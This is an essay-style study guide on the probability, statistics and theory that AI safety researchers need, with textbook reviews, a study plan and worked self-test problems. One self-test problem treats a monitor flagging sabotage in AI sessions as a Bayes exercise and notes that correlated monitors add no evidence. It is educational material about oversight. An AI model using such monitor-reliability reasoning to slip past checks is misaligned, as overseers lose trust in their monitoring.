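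A newer guide, *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (Nanda, 2025), allows at most a month for the basics. It then recommends two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, followed by longer ones. Nanda argues that projects show beginners which gaps in their knowledge matter, and he warns against spending months reading papers before writing any code. ARENA (2025), a training programme for research engineers, lasts only four to five weeks, including an optional first week on the fundamentals of neural networks.

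Experimenters use probability constantly, but mostly the same few parts, such as variances, standard errors, likelihood, KL divergence and paired comparisons. They disagree more about how much linear algebra is needed. Knowing eigenvectors is a bonus according to Nanda and Smith and a list of prerequisites on HDU CS Wiki, a Chinese-language study site. Others consider a weak grasp of them a real handicap.

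A first course in probability is enough to understand some current research. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) reviews the field for readers with introductory undergraduate probability and statistics and some knowledge of AI. In one example, a developer wants a model to decline to answer when a risk score is high, but for at most a chosen share of prompts, say 5%. The developer scores the model's answers to 99 prompts from past users and sets the threshold at the 95th lowest score. If the next prompt comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the model declines 5% of the time.

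This argument doesn't assume anything about the shape of the distribution of scores. But it bounds only how often the model declines, not how often it gives a harmful answer, and it fails if users start sending different kinds of prompts. A first course in probability is enough to understand both limitations.

The quick route may teach a beginner to produce results in a month, but it is weak on how to interpret them. Nanda advises beginners who are exploring a model to make a new plot every few minutes. At one every three minutes, that is 160 plots in an eight-hour day. If each plot tested for an effect that didn't exist, about eight would still be "significant" at the 5% level. A beginner can guard against this by treating a striking plot as a hypothesis and testing it on fresh data, but Nanda and Smith's list doesn't include multiple comparisons, confidence intervals or Bayes' theorem.

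### The case for foundations

The main argument for theory is that experiments on today's models may not show the behavior of much more capable ones. If a safety method has to work on the first AI system that can improve itself, developers can't test it on such a system beforehand, so they would need a theory that predicts when the method works.

Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, is the best-known recent convert to this view. In *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026), he calls mathematics critical to understanding the theoretical foundation of a technology. In September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which he founded with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he says that nobody yet has the right ideas for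 making superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are used to working on problems without known answers.

MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester and develop methods for quantifying AI risks, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*. It has an initial $10 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, reports that the institute is also hiring theorists from physics and computer science. Its first full research semester starts in January 2027, so for now it is evidence only that funders and prominent mathematicians take the argument seriously.

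Other programmes for theorists also ask for a lot of mathematics. MATS, which trains new safety researchers under mentors, looks for "deep mathematical maturity" for its theory track. That track includes agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to reason and pursue goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pioneered this subject, and its research guide started from logic, computability and probability. One reader complained that nobody could get through all the subjects in John Wentworth's *Study Guide* in a reasonable time, but approved of its advice to skip prerequisites until they are necessary.

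Even in theoretical research, though, people can learn on the job. Dovetail (2026), an agent foundations group, advertised a ten-week fellowship in graduate-level mathematics open to both enthusiastic undergraduates and researchers with doctorates.

Singular learning theory, developed by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, shows what the extra mathematics can add. Suppose a statistical model has d adjustable parameters and a researcher has n observations. The probability of the data, averaged over the prior, is the P(E) in Bayes' theorem. A standard result for large n is

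−log P(data) ≈ n × L + (d/2) × log n

where L is the average loss at the best parameter values. The second term acts as a penalty for complexity. The proof assumes that moving away from the best values in any direction makes the predictions worse. Neural networks violate this assumption, because many different parameter settings give identical predictions. Watanabe proved that a number λ, which is never more than d/2 and is often much smaller, then replaces d/2. If a statistical model has two parameters but only their product affects its predictions, and the best product is zero, λ is ½ instead of 1.

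A neural network with billions of parameters can therefore be much simpler, in this sense, than its size suggests. An engineer can estimate λ with software without knowing why the formula holds. Calculating λ exactly, or extending the theory, usually requires algebraic geometry, which mathematicians normally learn in graduate school.

Some theory is also useful to experimenters. At each layer, the language model Llama-3.1-8B represents a token as a list of 4,096 numbers, which we can treat as a direction in space. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A similarity of 0.1 is therefore more than six standard deviations from zero, although it would look negligible for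 two arrows drawn on paper. Vectors from a real model often share a component, so the researcher should also check how similar unrelated vectors from that model are.

### An old syllabus and a failed course

Leike's *AI safety syllabus* (2016) recommended a much longer route than Nanda does. Leike considered a degree in mathematics and computer science ideal and called a PhD "usually a prerequisite" for a research job. There were no capable language models to experiment on in 2016, so beginners could do less without theory. In April 2024, 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that hosts the syllabus, added a notice that the field had progressed substantially and that readers should use newer courses.

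The textbooks on Leike's list are still good, but a reader who runs evaluations should choose different chapters. Leike recommended chapters 1 to 12 of Larry Wasserman's *All of Statistics*. An editor's note lists chapters 1 to 4, 9 and 13 as the most relevant, which leaves out the chapters on the bootstrap, hypothesis testing and Bayesian inference. Leike also recommended the first three parts of David MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, but these are mostly about compressing data and sending it over noisy channels, and most of the material on inference is in the fourth part.

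RAISE tried to build an online course for people who wanted to enter the field. Its prerequisites curriculum has 20 levels of logic, set theory and computability, but no probability. The curriculum's page describes it as useful for agent foundations but not for machine learning. The team planned to add other topics but never did.

According to *RAISE post mortem*, written by RAISE's founder, the project took about two years. More than 80 people volunteered to write material, but most didn't contribute consistently. The project rarely had secure funding, and it closed after a major research organisation and a grant-making fund declined to support it further. In 2021 the founder added that a newer course from Cambridge looked more promising because it used existing materials, which he considered far easier than writing new ones.

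RAISE closed mainly because it ran out of money and support, so its failure is only weak evidence about whether safety researchers should study logic. It is better evidence that a special mathematics course for AI safety is not worth creating when good textbooks already exist.

Most of the disagreement between the two sides is about which research matters. Researchers have little reason to study algebraic geometry if they think experiments on current models will make later ones safe, and little reason to hurry into experiments if they think they won't. Both sides need basic probability, because anyone who reports results from a model needs it and theorists need it before anything harder.

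University prerequisites follow the same division. One AI course at Brown University requires basic probability and statistics and the ability to write short proofs. Stanford's *EE 378B*, a more theoretical course, also requires mathematical analysis and inequalities such as Chebyshev's.

The advice on both sides comes from experience, which can mislead. A researcher who studied a lot of mathematics years ago may not notice how often she relies on it, and one who never studied it can't easily tell which ideas she has missed.

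### Textbooks for a first course

*Introduction to Probability* by Joseph Blitzstein and Jessica Hwang (second edition, 2019) suits a beginner who knows some calculus. It is the textbook for Harvard's Stat 110, and the book, lectures and many solved problems are free online. It is especially good at explaining why results are true, often with a story instead of algebra. It has little on estimation or hypothesis testing.

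Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis wrote another book called *Introduction to Probability* (second edition, 2008) for their course at MIT. It is more concise than Blitzstein and Hwang's, and it includes chapters on both Bayesian and frequentist inference. The book isn't free, but MIT's video lectures are. Most people need only one of these two books, and Blitzstein and Hwang's is easier to study without a teacher.

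Orloff and Bloom's *Introduction to Probability and Statistics*, the MIT course 18.05, is the best free choice for someone who wants to reach statistics quickly. It teaches Bayesian and frequentist methods side by side and has problem sets with solutions, but it covers regression only briefly.

Wasserman's *All of Statistics* (2004) covers the material of several university courses in one volume. It is excellent for a reader who is comfortable with mathematics and wants an overview of the main topics and how they relate. The explanations are short, there is little advice about messy data, and the book isn't free.

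### Textbooks for data analysis

*Regression and Other Stories* (2020), by Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Aki Vehtari, is the most useful of these books for evaluators and policy researchers. It requires little mathematics beyond algebra. Readers learn to simulate data with a known effect and check whether their analysis recovers it. The book covers study design and causal claims well but does not teach hierarchical models. The authors provide a free PDF.

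Richard McElreath's *Statistical Rethinking* (second edition, 2020) teaches Bayesian analysis from the beginning, including the hierarchical models that suit grouped questions and small numbers of runs. Readers write code throughout, which makes each model's assumptions hard to ignore. The book barely covers how to run frequentist tests. McElreath's lectures are free, but the book is not.

*Bayesian Data Analysis* (third edition, 2013), by Gelman and five co-authors, is a graduate text that is free for non-commercial use. Leike recommended chapters 2, 4 and 5, on simple models, large samples and hierarchical models. Evaluators would also benefit from chapter 6, on checking whether a model fits. The book is a poor first text because it moves fast and assumes the reader already knows probability well.

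Jaynes's *Probability Theory* is worth reading for its account of what a prior represents. It is openly hostile to frequentist statistics, and Jaynes died before finishing it. It isn't free, and it is unsuitable as anyone's only book.

### Textbooks for machine learning and theory

MacKay's book (2003) is free online, and the University of Edinburgh recommends it to machine learning students as a terse introduction to probability. Chapter 2 introduces entropy and KL divergence in a few pages, and the book's exercises are unusually good. Its account of neural networks is far too old for anyone who wants to understand language models.

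Kevin Murphy's *Probabilistic Machine Learning* has two volumes, published in 2022 and 2023, and both are free. It explains almost all of modern machine learning in terms of probability. At well over a thousand pages, it works better for looking things up than for reading through.

Roman Vershynin's *High-Dimensional Probability*, first published in 2018 and free on his website, is for readers who already know probability and linear algebra well. It explains how random vectors and averages behave, including the fact mentioned above about random directions. Experimenters can stop after the first three chapters.

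Hoeffding's inequality, which Vershynin covers early, is the kind of result theorists rely on. If n independent trials each give a result between 0 and 1, their average differs from its expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). For 1,000 trials and an error of 0.1, this bound is about 4 in a billion, while Chebyshev's inequality gives 2.1% if the success rate is 30%. For 100 trials, however, Chebyshev's bound is tighter, at 21% compared with Hoeffding's 27%.

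Leike suggested Rick Durrett's *Probability: Theory and Examples* for mathematically inclined readers. It builds probability on measure theory, the branch of mathematics that defines size for very general sets. Readers need a course in analysis first. Durrett provides a free copy.

Mathematicians who already know this material mainly need an introduction to the safety problems. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* ran for six weeks in late 2025, and the Fields Institute's *Lecture 05* (2026) is part of a Toronto series, *Mathematics for AI Safety*.

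### What each kind of work requires

| Work | Task | Skill | Where to learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running evaluations | Estimate a success or failure rate from a few runs | Binomial distribution, intervals | Orloff and Bloom |
| Running evaluations | Compare models on grouped questions | Paired differences, hierarchical models | *Regression and Other Stories*, then *Statistical Rethinking* |
| Interpretability and training | Decide whether a pattern inside a model is real | Covariance, random vectors, multiple comparisons | Blitzstein and Hwang, then Vershynin's third chapter; Orloff and Bloom for testing |
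| Interpretability and training | Understand a loss function or a KL penalty | Likelihood, entropy, KL divergence | MacKay's second chapter, then Murphy's first volume |
| Forecasting and policy | Update a forecast and use it in a decision | Bayes' theorem, expected value | Orloff and Bloom |
| Forecasting and policy | Judge a trial or a trend line | Regression, power, causal inference | *Regression and Other Stories* |
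| Theory | Limit the probability of a large error | Concentration inequalities such as Hoeffding's | Vershynin |
| Theory | Prove how a learning system behaves in the long run | Analysis, measure theory | Durrett |

Forecasters also need practice. They can write down probabilities for questions that resolve within months, on a platform such as Metaculus or in a private file, and then calculate their Brier scores.

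People who read evaluations but don't run them need to learn less than the table suggests. An adviser can catch many common errors by calculating a posterior from a base rate, putting an interval around a result such as 3 successes in 10 trials, and asking how many tests the developer ran.

### A suggested order of study

The order below is a suggestion for someone who knows some calculus and wants to do empirical work, and the hours are rough guesses. The first level of the RAISE course had 45 pages of reading, and *AI Safety Prerequisites Course* estimates that the level could take someone new to logic 10 hours. At that rate, a 600-page textbook would take about 130 hours, so reading selected chapters makes sense.

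| Step | Material | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Conditional probability, random variables, expectation | Blitzstein and Hwang, chapters 1 to 4, with the Stat 110 lectures | 45 |
| 2. Continuous distributions, covariance, limit theorems | Blitzstein and Hwang, parts of chapters 5, 7 and 10 | 25 |
| 3. Estimation, intervals, tests | The statistics half of Orloff and Bloom's course | 30 |
| 4. Simulation, regression, study design | Selected chapters of *Regression and Other Stories* | 30 |
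| 5. Entropy and KL divergence | MacKay, chapter 2 | 5 |
| 6. A real analysis | Recalculating the error bars of a published evaluation from its raw results | 15 |

The total is 150 hours, or 15 weeks at ten hours a week. Someone who wants to follow Nanda's advice and start experiments within a month could spend about 30 hours on conditional probability and confidence intervals, then learn the rest when a project needs it. The sixth step is worth doing early, because people working with raw results have to make decisions that are already made for them in textbook exercises, such as whether to count a crashed run as a failure.

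Evaluators should go on to *Statistical Rethinking*, which might take another 80 hours. Future theorists need several hundred hours more, starting with analysis and linear algebra. A participant in a course on proving properties of AI systems also warns, in *My experience building mathematical ML skills with a course*, that learning the necessary probability and linear algebra takes a lot of time.

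Doing exercises matters more than finishing the reading. Leike recommends doing plenty of them, because people can easily think they understand a topic when they don't. Nanda suggests explaining a technique to a language model and asking it to criticise the explanation as if someone else wrote it, since models tend to flatter their users. A short simulation is a more reliable way to check a numerical answer. For example, someone who thinks an event has an 8% probability can generate 100,000 random cases and count how often it occurs.

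### Five self-test problems

A reader who can solve all five can probably skip the first three steps and MacKay's chapter.

1. One session in 500 involves sabotage. A monitor flags 90% of those sessions and 2% of honest ones. What is the probability that a flagged session involves sabotage? What is it if a second monitor with the same error rates also flags the session?
2. A model fails once in 500 independent trials. What is the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate?
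3. A benchmark has 50 documents with eight questions each, and a model scores 60%. The correlation between two answers about the same document is 0.25. What is the standard error of the score, as an estimate for similar documents and questions?
4. Before further training, a model answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. Afterwards it gives each answer half the time. What is KL(new‖old)? Roughly how many answers from the new model would it take, on average, to favour "new" over "old" by 20 to 1?
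5. A researcher tries 12 prompts, runs each 25 times, and reports that the best one succeeded 17 times. If every prompt really has a 50% success rate, any one of them succeeds at least 17 times with probability 5.4%. How surprising is her result?

Brief answers:

1. The prior odds are 1 to 499 and the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.02 = 45, so the posterior odds are 45 to 499, or about 8%. If the monitors' errors are independent, a second flag multiplies the odds by 45 again and the probability rises to 80%. If the second monitor is a copy that always agrees with the first, it stays at 8%.
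2. The bound is the rate at which one failure or none would happen only 5% of the time. If λ is the expected number of failures, the probability of at most one is about e^(−λ)(1 + λ). This equals 0.05 at λ = 4.74, so the bound is 4.74 / 500, or about 0.95%. With no failures it would have been 0.6%.
3. The design effect is 1 + 0.25 × 7 = 2.75, so the 400 answers are worth about 145 independent ones. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 145), or 4.1 percentage points. Ignoring the grouping would give 2.4.
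4. KL(new‖old) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) = 0.22 nats. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a log likelihood ratio of 3.0, so it takes about 3.0 / 0.22, or 13 to 14 answers.
5. The chance that at least one of the 12 prompts does this well is 1 − 0.946¹², or about 49%, so the result isn't surprising at all. She should run the winning prompt again and report only the new runs.
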